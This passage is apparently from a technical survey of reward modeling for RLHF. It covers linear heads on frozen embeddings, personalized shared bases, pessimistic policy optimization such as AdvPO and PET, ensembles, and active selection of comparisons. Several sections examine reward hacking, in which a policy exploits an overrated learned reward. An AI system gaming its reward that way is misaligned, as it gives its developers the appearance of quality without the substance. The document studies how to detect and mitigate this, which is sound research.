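| Gemma-2-9B-it | RewardBench | 75.9% | 77.0% | 83.0% |

For Gemma-2B-RM, random heads account for about 70% of the improvement, so most of it comes from adapting to the category and less from the choice of basis. The single head was not adapted in this way. The "users" here are benchmark categories, which are probably more consistent than people.

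Luo and colleagues give a flawed derivation that the best preference direction is approximately an eigenvector of the covariance. They first center the differences, which removes the main signal in the labels, the average direction from rejected to preferred responses. With centered differences and a penalty on ‖w‖², the loss is smallest at w = 0. If w must instead have length 1 and the gaps are small, the likelihood favors the direction with the *least* variance. Luo and colleagues miss this because they approximate 1 − σ(t) by 1/2 + ct without giving the sign of c, which is negative (c = −1/4).

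The experiments don't depend on the derivation, and the construction has a statistical advantage. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses turns z into −z but leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so without the centering, the labels would not affect the components, and a developer could compute them from unlabeled pairs. The d-dimensional theory applies with d = 100 to a head fitted to 100 such components, as long as the true reward is linear in them.

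### When the preference lies in a low-variance direction

That last condition can easily fail. Suppose the two responses in a pair differ in length by ±1 and in a correctness feature by ±0.1, independently of each other. Let the true weights be 0.2 on length and 20 on correctness, so correctness changes the reward gap by 2 and length changes it by 0.2. The first principal component is length, which accounts for 99% of the variance. A head that keeps only this component predicts 52% of choices correctly, while a head with both features predicts 88%.

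Ridge regression handles this case better. With λ = 0.0001 and plenty of data, it retains about 92% of the weight on correctness, because it fits the labels, which depend on that direction. The theorem of Marteau-Ferey and colleagues addresses the risk with a source condition, which limits how much of θ* can lie in directions with small eigenvalues. A weight of 20 in such a direction makes the bias term large. Rescaling the features would also change the outcome, since a correctness feature 100 times larger would be the first component.

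Luo and colleagues' results show a mild version of this. The first component had the best overall accuracy of any single head on both benchmarks, about the same as a trained head. But with Gemma-2B-RM, the best head for humor was number 9 (counting from 0), with 96% accuracy against 69% for the trained head, and the best for reasoning was number 32. With Llama3-8B-RM, the best head for linguistic creativity was number 37. Picking the best of 100 heads on a test of some 80 examples inflates its score, though the best of 100 heads guessing at random would score only about 65%. A developer who kept only the first ten components would have lost the best heads for reasoning and linguistic creativity. Adaptation stopped improving beyond 100 heads, but it used too few examples to show whether later components matter.

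The number of components is therefore best chosen on held-out comparisons, and not by the share of variance retained.

### A basis shared across people

People's preferences differ, but fitting a separate head for each person would require thousands of comparisons from everyone. A shared basis avoids this by writing person u's weights as θ_u = Vw_u, where the K columns of the matrix V are reward directions in the embedding space. Everyone shares V, so only the K numbers in w_u have to be learned for each person.

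With 1,000 people, d = 2,048 and K = 8, the number of weights drops from about two million to 24,384, of which 16,384 belong to V. Each new person adds 8 weights. Once V is fixed, fitting a person's weights is ordinary logistic regression on the projected differences Vᵀz. By the d/(2n) rule, keeping the estimation error to 0.05 in log loss takes 80 comparisons for 8 weights and 20,480 comparisons for 2,048 weights. Learning V and the personal weights together is not a convex problem, however, because the reward depends on their product.

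*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model along with the basis, then freezes both for new users. Its artificial raters each like or dislike 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length. With 32 learned features and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new raters, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. If every combination of likes and dislikes is equally likely, identifying a rater takes 13 bits, but 10 yes-or-no answers provide at most 10, so perfect prediction was impossible.

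Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same 10 comparisons gave no improvement. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without knowing who made each choice don't capture how people differ. This is plausible, since opposite tastes cancel in pooled data. But the ordinary model's last layer has 2,048 weights, compared with 32 in theirs, so the number of weights may explain the failure just as well.

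*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the version closest to the linear theory. It learns V on frozen 4,096-dimensional embeddings and requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and sum to 1. It was tested on artificial users made by mixing ten reward models, so a low-dimensional basis exists by construction. After nine comparisons, accuracy for new users was 93%, against 86% for one head shared by everyone. For 20 people who judged summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons each, LoRe reached about 66% and the shared head about 60%. The largest gain was on PRISM, which records the preferences of people in 75 countries. With about four comparisons per new user, LoRe reached 71% and the shared head 61%.

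The PRISM result is probably wrong. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code stored preferred responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so rejected responses reached the model in brackets and quotation marks. A head could separate the two by punctuation alone. Correcting this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. Bose and colleagues confirmed in correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

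Eldagla and colleagues then split each person's weights into an average and a personal deviation, with no restriction on sign. On 200 people from Community Alignment, the average direction raised accuracy by 3 points over the original reward model. The personal deviations changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19. For 60 new people, adapting the weights lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with 5 comparisons and by 0.5 with 50.

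These results don't show that people want the same things, because the method could miss weak differences in taste. It recovered strong artificial preferences that the researchers planted in PRISM's embeddings, raising accuracy from 54% to 83% with 15 pairs per person. But without a penalty, fitting 8 weights to 50 comparisons raises log loss by about 0.08, while a head that is right 67% of the time improves on coin flipping by only about 0.06. At that size, adaptation would improve predictions only if personal taste were more informative than everything people share. The absence of any gain among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs is stronger evidence, because about 60% of their pairs went into the fit, so fitting the weights raises their log loss by at most about 0.027.

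### What a borrowed basis leaves out

If a new person cares about a direction outside the span of V, more comparisons from that person cannot recover it. Their fitted weights converge to the best approximation within the span, with the same kind of bias that missing features cause. LoRe's restriction on signs limits the possible rewards further, because each person's reward must be a weighted average of the basis rewards. If V has only one column, everyone therefore has the same reward. Allowing negative weights on that column lets two people have opposite preferences, which raised accuracy from 51% to 89% in Eldagla and colleagues' artificial data.

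The shared part could extend deeper into the network. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) uses an adapter for each person that is the product of a matrix shared by everyone and a smaller personal matrix. This can create features that the frozen embedding lacks, but φ then changes during training.

Adding raters helps more than collecting extra labels from the same raters. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a reward model's average loss on the training raters and its loss on the whole population. As the number of comparisons per rater grows, the bound falls to a floor that only more raters can lower. Suppose the loss ranges from 0 to 1 and its average varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.1. At 95% confidence, the floor is then about 0.15 with 20 raters and 0.007 with 2,000. LoRe learned its basis for summaries from 20 raters.

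For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every comparison comes from a different person. Collecting data this way would defeat the purpose, because one comparison gives almost no information about a rater's K personal weights, and V can separate people's tastes only if at least some raters label several pairs.

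## Pessimism on last-layer features during policy training

Most of the language-model experiments so far measured how well a reward head ranks existing responses. Policy training is a harder test because it searches for responses with high reward and so finds those that the head overrates. The learned reward then keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls, a failure called overoptimization or reward hacking. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvPO in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. AdvPO aims to prevent this failure with a pessimistic linear head. It starts from an ordinary reward model, trained in all its layers, then treats the last-layer embedding as fixed.

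Before AdvPO, Bayesian REX (2020) placed all the uncertainty in the head, using a posterior distribution over a linear reward head on frozen features in Atari games. AdvPO uses an ellipsoid instead of a posterior, and a language model with seven billion parameters.

### The worst head in the ellipsoid

AdvPO summarizes the reward model's training data in the matrix

M_D = λI + Σᵢ [φ(xᵢ, y_w)φ(xᵢ, y_w)ᵀ + φ(xᵢ, y_l)φ(xᵢ, y_l)ᵀ],

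where the sum runs over the compared pairs. It then considers every head θ with ‖θ − θ̂‖_{M_D} ≤ b, where θ̂ is the trained head, and trains the policy π to maximize

min_θ θᵀg − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where g = φ̄(π) − v.

Here v is the average embedding of a set of reference responses to the same prompts, and π_ref is the starting policy. The inner problem minimizes a linear function over an ellipsoid, so it has an exact solution. The worst head is

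θ̂ − b · M_D⁻¹g / ‖g‖_{M_D⁻¹},

and the policy's worst-case reward relative to the references is θ̂ᵀg − b‖g‖_{M_D⁻¹}. Apart from the KL term, this is the score from the pessimistic algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, with a different matrix and radius. A developer can compute M_D⁻¹ once, before policy training, and then score each response with the worst head. Holding that head fixed during a gradient step still gives the exact gradient, because a small change in the head has no first-order effect at the minimum.

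Earlier methods penalized each response for its own uncertainty. AdvPO instead penalizes the uncertainty in the policy's average reward relative to the reference, which is never more pessimistic, by the triangle inequality. For example, suppose a policy produces two responses equally often, and their embeddings differ from the reference by u and −u. Every head gives this policy the same average reward as the reference, so AdvPO's penalty is zero. Penalizing each response separately would subtract b‖u‖_{M_D⁻¹} from the average reward, even though the uncertainty cancels in that average.

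Zhang and colleagues say the references should have a positive true reward on average. That condition has no clear meaning, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies. The reason for using v in the linear theory is a better reason for using references. If the references come from π_ref, the best policy scores at least zero and is no worse than π_ref whenever the ellipsoid contains the true head. In their test of overoptimization, Zhang and colleagues instead used the preferred response from each pair in the dataset. The policy may be unable to match those responses, in which case its score can be negative.

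### Results on dialogue and summarization

The 2024 experiments used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH) and TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries. In the first experiment, a 13-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced human judgment. It labeled the comparisons used to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with 30% of pairs mislabeled at random. Policy training used no KL penalty. Under PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With AdvPO, the gold reward did not fall on either dataset. The uncertainty computed from M_D grew with the gap between learned and gold reward. On TL;DR, the disagreement among three separate 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked that gap less well.

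The second experiment used human preferences and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives AdvPO's win and loss percentages on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts.

| Opponent of AdvPO | HH, win–loss | TL;DR, win–loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |
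| Same uncertainty, penalized per response | 36.0–24.5 | 67–30 |
| Three 3B reward models | 43.0–30.5 | 77–20 |
| Five low-rank adapters | 65.5–19.0 | 84–16 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

Against PPO on HH, AdvPO won 62 prompts and lost 40, a difference of about two standard errors. The margin on TL;DR is much larger, but pessimism probably explains only part of it, because the margin shrinks from 57 points to 16 when PPO also uses reference responses. In theory, subtracting a reference reward under a fixed head does not change which policy is best, so any help it gave PPO must have come from how training proceeds, perhaps through less noisy gradients.

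The choice of checkpoints also favored AdvPO. Zhang and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint with the highest learned reward, which overoptimization inflates. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty not keep rising.

### Tests since 2024

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) found no public code for AdvPO, so they wrote their own for *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compared it with ordinary policy-gradient training, an ensemble of three reward models, and their own method, SignCert-PO. The table shows how often a gold model preferred each policy's responses to the dataset's reference responses.

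| Task and model | Starting policy | No uncertainty penalty | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 47.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 69.1% | 72.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
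| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

AdvPO greatly improved results with Pythia 1B. On summaries, it made no difference with Qwen2.5 3B and made results worse with Qwen2.5 1.5B. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it did little more than undo the damage from training. Some of the AdvPO figures come from a single run. Ono and colleagues also tuned every method on the gold model's verdicts, which a developer with only the learned reward could not do.

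SignCert-PO also perturbs only the head. For each prompt it samples several responses and computes each one's advantage A, its reward minus the group's average. The smallest change in the head that flips the sign of A has length |A|/‖φ(x, y) − φ̄‖, where φ̄ is the group's average embedding. The method gives less weight to responses whose sign is easy to flip, and even reverses the most fragile ones. It needs no training data, so it doesn't account for which directions the comparisons covered. On this task, discounting near-ties helped more than AdvPO's covariance matrix did. Weighting by |A| alone gave 54.3% with Pythia 1B, which accounts for more than half of SignCert-PO's lead over AdvPO.

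Ono and colleagues are partly right to argue that a single worst head can't separate reliable from unreliable responses. The worst head depends on the policy's average embedding, so the correction uses the same direction for every response, however certain a particular ranking is. But the size of the correction differs between responses, since it depends on how far each embedding lies along that direction.

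### Single embeddings and differences

The least visible departure from the theory is in M_D, which sums outer products of single embeddings. The Bradley–Terry likelihood depends only on feature differences, so the corresponding matrix is nΣ_D + λI. Zhang and colleagues take their confidence bound from a theorem on generalized linear models, in which each observation depends on one feature vector. A step in that proof fails for comparisons because the derivative of the likelihood equations, Σᵢ σ′(θᵀzᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ, can be zero in a direction where M_D is large.

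The four-action example shows the consequences with n = 500, the misleading label, a₃ as the reference, λ = 0 and b² = 15, the largest value that Zhang and colleagues tried.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty from single embeddings | Penalty from differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.46 | 0.17 | 3.88 |
| a₂ | −1 | 1.36 | 0.17 | 3.87 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

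The first feature appears in 500 compared pairs, but it differs between the two responses in only one of them. M_D counts every appearance, so the penalty on a₁ almost disappears and AdvPO would pick it. The best response, a₄, gets a larger penalty. When it uses feature differences instead, the algorithm picks a₃ and loses only 0.1.

Using M_D mostly makes the penalty too small. Since zzᵀ is at most twice the sum of the two single outer products, the penalty from M_D is never more than √2 times the penalty from differences, but it can be far smaller. The formula for the worst head is correct for any positive definite matrix, but the claim that the ellipsoid contains the true head no longer holds with M_D and would need the matrix built from differences. Ono and colleagues derive that matrix, with each pair weighted by the sigmoid's slope, in a Bayesian version of their method.

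*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, has the reverse mismatch. It builds its matrix H from embedding differences but computes the uncertainty √(φᵀH⁻¹φ) from a single embedding. The part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt then widens the interval for each response, so two intervals can overlap even when the data are sufficient to determine which response is better. Computing the uncertainty from embedding differences as well avoids this.

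### The size of the ellipsoid

Zhang and colleagues treat b² as a setting to tune and try 1, 5, 10 and 15. These values are tiny by the standards of the theory. At 15, the squared differences between the training pairs' reward gaps under θ̂ and under any other head in the ellipsoid sum to at most 30. For a linear head on d = 4,096 fixed features, the expected total squared error under large-sample theory is at least 4d = 16,384. A total of 30 would be plausible only if the comparisons had about seven effective dimensions. In practice, b therefore sets the strength of a penalty, and the ellipsoid has no stated probability of containing the true head.

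Other work sets the penalty by a rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the pessimistic reward μ − σ²/(2β) for a response whose reward has a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², where β is the KL coefficient. At β = 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a penalty of 2.5. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a large-sample lower bound on each response's reward in best-of-N selection and proves that the loss shrinks as 1/√n. A bound for one response can be much tighter than one derived from an ellipsoid that must hold in all d directions at once.

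### Features trained on the same comparisons

Correcting the matrix and the radius would not make the theory apply, because AdvPO's embedding was trained on the same comparisons that M_D summarizes. The proof of Lemma 3.1 requires each label's noise to have mean zero given the feature differences, but once φ has been trained on the labels, those differences partly depend on the noise. Training probably also spreads the embeddings along directions that separate preferred from rejected responses, including directions that do so only by chance, and these directions then appear well tested in the matrix.

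Refitting the head on fresh comparisons would restore the guarantee if the true reward is linear in the trained features. AdvPO's gold-model experiment, which reserved half of each dataset for policy training, had the data to do this.

*RewardUQ* gives a practical reason to try it. Its Bayesian linear head worked much better on embeddings from reward models already trained on about 26 million pairs than on embeddings from general language models. The linear head had the best combined score for accuracy and confidence in most settings, although an ensemble of small neural heads did better on UltraFeedback. The tests did not include policy training, and the theory would require that none of the new comparisons were among the 26 million.

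Weaker evidence, which doesn't require fresh data, is that uncertainty in the head may reflect uncertainty in the whole network. Ono and colleagues randomly perturbed all the weights of a fully trained Pythia 1B reward model and recorded how often each response's advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the head-only measure. They also prove that, to first order, the head-only measure never understates the change needed to flip a sign. It can therefore rank responses reasonably well while making all of them look safer than they are.

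Zhu and colleagues leave open the milder problem in which φ changes slowly, both for learning from a fixed dataset and for learning that collects new comparisons. A crude bound is that if training moves each embedding by at most η, the rewards from a head of length at most B change by at most Bη, and the gaps between them by at most 2Bη. With B = 2 and η = 0.1, that is 0.4 per gap, close to the statistical error of 0.45 in the running example with near-tied pairs. More comparisons would reduce the statistical error but not the drift in the embeddings.

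This treats movement of the features as misspecification, so poor coverage can magnify it. It also requires a bound on η for every response the policy might produce, but a developer can measure η only on existing responses. A satisfactory answer would use the particular directions in which training moves the features, and none of the later papers on AdvPO gives one.

### The constant that AdvPO drops

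To justify a linear head on trained features, Zhang and colleagues assume an infinitely wide network. The true reward is then a linear function of the embedding plus a remainder, and their bound on the error is

|r*(x, y) − r̂(x, y)| ≤ b‖φ(x, y)‖_{M_D⁻¹} + c,

where c is a constant. AdvPO omits c because it is the same for every response. Leaving it out does not change which policy scores highest, but the score is no longer a lower bound on the true reward.

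The constant c only bounds the remainder, which can vary between responses, and policy training will favor responses where the remainder makes the learned reward too high. If the ellipsoid still contains the best linear head, the guarantee for pessimism holds with an extra loss of up to 2c, regardless of the amount of data. Misspecification makes this condition harder to meet because the fitted head can end up far from the best one.

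### Several heads on one backbone

Disagreement among reward models is another way to measure uncertainty, and it takes little computation when several heads share one network. Ahmed and colleagues proposed this design for linear heads. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses a partly trained Gemma 2B reward model, with nine more heads attached and the network then frozen. The ten heads together have 20,480 weights.

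With frozen features, training each head is the same convex problem. If the loss has a minimum, heads trained to convergence on the same pairs agree in every direction spanned by the pairs' feature differences. In directions orthogonal to those differences, gradient descent leaves each head at its random starting value, so the heads disagree. Their disagreement can reveal poor coverage, as can an ellipsoid built from the feature differences.

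Neither can reveal an error in the features. In the answer-length example, nearly all heads fitted to separate samples of 40,000 comparisons would estimate a gap within a few hundredths of −1.05, although the true gaps are −2.20 and 2.20.

Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that combining reward models in an ensemble does not remove errors that all the members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) represents the members' errors on a response as a vector. Disagreement measures only how the errors differ between members, so it misses any amount added to all of them. If each error has variance 1 and any two have correlation 0.5, averaging ten members lowers the error variance to 0.55, and no number of members lowers it below 0.5.

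Ensemble members with different features can disagree in more ways. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of low-rank adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. But adapter ensembles may still share errors that come from the pretrained model and the labels, and AdvPO easily beat one in the 2024 tests.

### A pessimistic reward model without a confidence set

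Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a trained reward model r to minimize

[average reward of the best-of-N policy − average reward of a reference policy] + w · (total Bradley–Terry loss).

Both averages use r, and the best-of-N policy picks the response that r scores highest. Each step samples several responses per prompt, lowers the reward of the highest-scoring one relative to the reference, and raises it again where the comparisons support it. PET needs no ellipsoid or matrix, so it can train the whole network. The weight w controls the degree of pessimism and has to be tuned, like AdvPO's b.

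On TL;DR, best-of-N selection with the original reward model beat the human summary 32.0% of the time, and PET raised this to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then ran PPO on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the dataset's responses but still generally matched or beat DPO and two pessimistic variants of it. This fits the linear theory, in which the risk comes from untested feature directions rather than from KL distance itself. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) adds responses designed to fool the reward model to its training data. Compared with baselines that included ensemble penalties, this mainly made training more stable and improved the best policy only slightly.

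Applied to a linear head on frozen features, PET becomes a convex problem. For small corrections, its solution is about

θ̂ − (1/w)H⁻¹g, where H = Σᵢ σ′(θ̂ᵀzᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ.

This has the same form as AdvPO's worst head, but H uses feature differences because the Bradley–Terry loss does. PET thus avoids AdvPO's mismatch without computing a matrix.

The four-action example shows a different weakness of the method. Let a₃ be the reference and suppose the best-of-N policy sees all four responses. After the misleading label, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the first weight up and the pessimistic term pushes it down. For any w up to 2, they balance when the weight is exactly zero, which gives a₁ and a₄ the same reward. A policy that maximizes this reward may pick either one, although a₁ is worse by 1. The policy with the best worst case would choose a₁ with probability w/2, or 5% of the time at w = 0.1,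 but the developer can't tell from the reward model alone which of the tied policies to use. If the objective had included a KL penalty throughout, the best policy for the final reward would be unique, and it would be the pessimistic one. Xu and colleagues leave the penalty out because they find it makes the method too pessimistic.

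## Choosing comparisons that narrow the confidence set

AdvPO and PET work with the comparisons already in the dataset, but a developer who is still collecting labels can choose which pairs to send to annotators. With φ frozen, the developer can estimate, before anyone labels a pair, how much that comparison will shrink the confidence set.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose an annotator is about to compare a pair with feature difference z, and let p = σ(θᵀz) be the probability that the annotator picks y₁. The label will add (s − p)z to the gradient of the log-likelihood. Only s is random, with variance p(1 − p), so the covariance of this term is

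p(1 − p)zzᵀ.

This is the Fisher information of the comparison. It doesn't depend on the answer. Summing it over the labeled pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity if necessary, gives the information matrix M, and M⁻¹ approximates the covariance of θ̂ in large samples. The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det M). D-optimal design therefore picks the pairs that make det M largest. For one new pair,

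det(M + p(1 − p)zzᵀ) = det M · (1 + p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z),

so the best choice has the highest score p(1 − p) · zᵀM⁻¹z. The second factor is large when past comparisons say little about the direction of z. The first is largest, at 1/4, when the choice is even.

For example, let M be diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and let the current estimate of θ be (0.2, 1.5).

| Pair | z | p | p(1 − p) | zᵀM⁻¹z | Score |
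|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0.79 | 0.168 | 1.1 | 0.185 |
| C | (0, 3) | 0.989 | 0.011 | 9.0 | 0.098 |

B has the highest score. A is nearly a tie, but past comparisons have already tested its direction. C has by far the greatest uncertainty, but its answer is easy to predict. Labeling B changes M to the matrix with rows (10.168, −0.168) and (−0.168, 1.168), whichever answer the annotator gives. The determinant rises from 10 to 11.85, which shrinks the area of the confidence ellipse by 8%, and the standard error of the second weight falls from 1 to 0.93. At the same estimate of θ, B's score drops to 0.156 and C's to 0.084, so the next choice would be another pair like B.

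The best pair can be one on which most annotators agree. Lengthening z in a fixed direction increases the uncertainty but makes the answer more predictable. The score peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where 92% of annotators agree. A pair with z = (0, 1.6) would have scored 0.195, slightly more than B.

The score also depends on the current estimate of θ, which may be poor. If the true second weight were 0.3, with M unchanged, C would score 1.85 and B 0.27, so the rule would have passed over a much better pair. This is a risk early on, when maximum likelihood tends to overestimate reward gaps.

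### D-optimal selection for reward models

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) tests this rule on language-model embeddings. Each round starts with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, which gives 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. The researchers draw 20,000 of these pairs at random, and the rule selects between 125 and 1,000 of those for labeling. A stronger reward model again provides the labels instead of human annotators. The reward model being trained is a three-layer network with 64 hidden units on frozen embeddings, and z comes from its last hidden layer.

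Finding the best batch exactly would require searching too many subsets, so Shen and colleagues approximate it. They give every candidate a weight of 1, differentiate the determinant with respect to each weight, and keep the candidates with the largest derivatives. The derivatives are proportional to the score above, with M computed from the whole pool. If M is invertible, the scores sum to the number of features, 64, so the average candidate scores 0.0032. If only one pair tests a given direction, it scores 1. The approximation therefore strongly favors pairs unlike anything else in the pool, which helps only if annotators can judge them. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier rounds to M.

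The experiments used the same three language models and Anthropic prompts as *Reusing Embeddings*. For each of 2,000 test prompts, Shen and colleagues ranked 500 responses and measured the rank correlation with the labeling model and the reward of the top response. Over five seeds, the two D-optimal rules beat the other six and gave steadier results. Their rivals included:

- choosing the pairs closest to a tie
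- choosing the largest predicted reward gaps
- maximizing the determinant without the factor p(1 − p)
- coresets, which are small subsets chosen to reproduce a fit to the full data
- BatchBALD, a Bayesian method

The third is the most useful comparison, because it isolates the value of accounting for how predictable the answer is.

Smaller batches with more frequent retraining made the D-optimal rules more efficient. Comparing responses across prompts generally helped every rule, especially the near-tie rule. But people may not be able to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a recipe, even though a reward model can easily do so.

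Only the embeddings were frozen in these experiments. Retraining changes the 64 features after each batch, so the information computed for a batch is based on the old features. The results support D-optimal selection as a heuristic for such networks, and Shen and colleagues suggest that it works because the embeddings are already close to linear features. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

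### Guarantees for chosen comparisons

In a remark in their 2023 paper, Zhu and colleagues had already suggested the simpler rule of comparing the two responses whose feature difference is longest in the norm of (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹. The rule ignores p(1 − p), so it would pick C in the table. In the four-action example, it would compare a₁ with a₃ or a₂ with a₄. Both pairs test the first weight, which a single misleading label had determined.

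In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) choose the whole dataset before collecting any labels. Their method computes how often to label each candidate pair to minimize the largest value of zᵀV⁻¹z over the candidates, where V is the data covariance of the chosen pairs. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, this minimum equals the feature dimension d if the candidates span the feature space. The data then cover every candidate pair well, so a greedy policy works without pessimism. After T comparisons, its loss on the worst prompt is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can improve on that order for every problem.

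The constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart, however. With d = 2,048, the theorems need at least d², or 4.2 million, comparisons. With that many comparisons, the upper bound on the expected loss is about 90, although the assumptions already limit the loss to 2, and the lower bound is 0.0017. The guarantee also requires having all the candidates in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time in an adversarial order, Scheid and colleagues prove that no selection rule can always succeed, because an important direction may not appear in time.

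*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) shows how choosing prompts at random can fail. In an example with 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights give the better response a reward 9.2 higher on every prompt. With probability about 90%, random selection misses the exceptional prompt and all 500 labels agree. Maximum likelihood then puts all the weight on the first feature and picks the wrong response to the exceptional prompt, which loses 9.2 in reward. This is the loss on the worst prompt, and the average loss over all 10,000 is 0.0009.

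The APO algorithm chooses the prompt and pair with the largest zᵀM⁻¹z. The bound on its worst-prompt loss falls as 1/√T and contains a factor of 1/√γ, whereas the bound for an earlier method contained 1/γ.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that uncertainty alone is the wrong target if the aim is to rank each pair correctly. A pair whose reward gap has a confidence interval from 2 to 6 needs no more labels, even though the interval is wide, because the sign of the gap is already clear. Their greedy rule picks the pair for which the interval's half-width minus the absolute estimated gap is largest. Suppose each candidate pair tests one of d coordinates, and all the true weights are 1 except for one equal to ε. Reducing uncertainty evenly takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 2,048 and ε =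 0.1, that is about 205,000 labels versus 2,100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Misordering the difficult pair loses only 0.1 in reward, so the saving matters more for ranking accuracy than for training a policy.

For policy training, the uncertainty that matters is about how the remaining candidate policies differ in reward. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) concludes that ruling out candidate policies is more efficient than learning as much as possible about the reward. The table above shows why. If the leading policies differ only in the first feature, labeling A lowers the variance of their estimated difference by 0.0024, compared with 0.0014 for B and zero for C, but D-optimal design would still pick B.

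### When the computed information is wrong

The formula p(1 − p)zzᵀ assumes that the reward is linear in the features. In the answer-length example, both kinds of prompt therefore get the same score, and the calculated uncertainty nearly disappears even though the fitted gap is wrong for both.

A design can also make a misspecified head worse. Suppose the only feature is length, with values 0, 1 and 3 for short, medium and very long answers, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. In the candidate pool, 90% of pairs compare a medium answer with a short one, and 10% compare a very long answer with a short one. Under random selection, the fitted weight tends to 0.32, which ranks the medium–short pairs correctly, and the head agrees with annotators on 68% of the pool. D-optimal selection starting from a weight of zero picks the pairs with very long answers, because their squared feature difference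 is nine times as large. If it keeps choosing them, the weight tends to −0.33 and agreement falls to 32%, while the computed standard error shrinks.

A developer can guard against this by labeling some randomly chosen pairs and checking the head's predictions on them. Alternatively, the developer can select pairs at random with unequal probabilities and weight each label by the inverse of its pair's selection probability, which restores the limit that selection with equal probabilities would give. Shen and colleagues mention a version of their method that samples candidates in proportion to their derivatives, which would make this weighting possible.

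Annotators may also be less reliable on the pairs a design selects. An extreme embedding can come from garbled text, an abrupt change of language or an answer to a different question. Suppose annotators guess on half of such pairs. For a true reward gap of 3, they then pick the better response 73% of the time instead of 95%, and a Bradley–Terry fit to these labels alone gives a gap of 0.98. Even if the guessing rate is known, each label provides only about one eighteenth of the information computed under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes no guessing.

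*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also uses D-optimal design, but to choose the annotator as well as the conversation. It gives each annotator a rationality parameter β. If β multiplies the reward gap inside the sigmoid, the information in a label becomes β²p(1 − p)zzᵀ, so halving β cuts the information from a near-tie to about a quarter. A separate β for each annotator helps when some annotators are generally less reliable, but not when everyone finds the same strange pair hard to judge.

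### Experiments against random selection

Das and colleagues report large gains for APO. On film reviews, with features from GPT-2, a reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 pairs that APO selected beat one trained on a random 40%. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences without noise, which favors any method that uses few labels. On Anthropic's dialogues, a policy trained with APO's reward model won 60% of comparisons against one whose reward model was trained on randomly selected pairs. Das and colleagues built that training set to make careful selection matter, and 56% of its pairs had reward gaps between −1 and 1.

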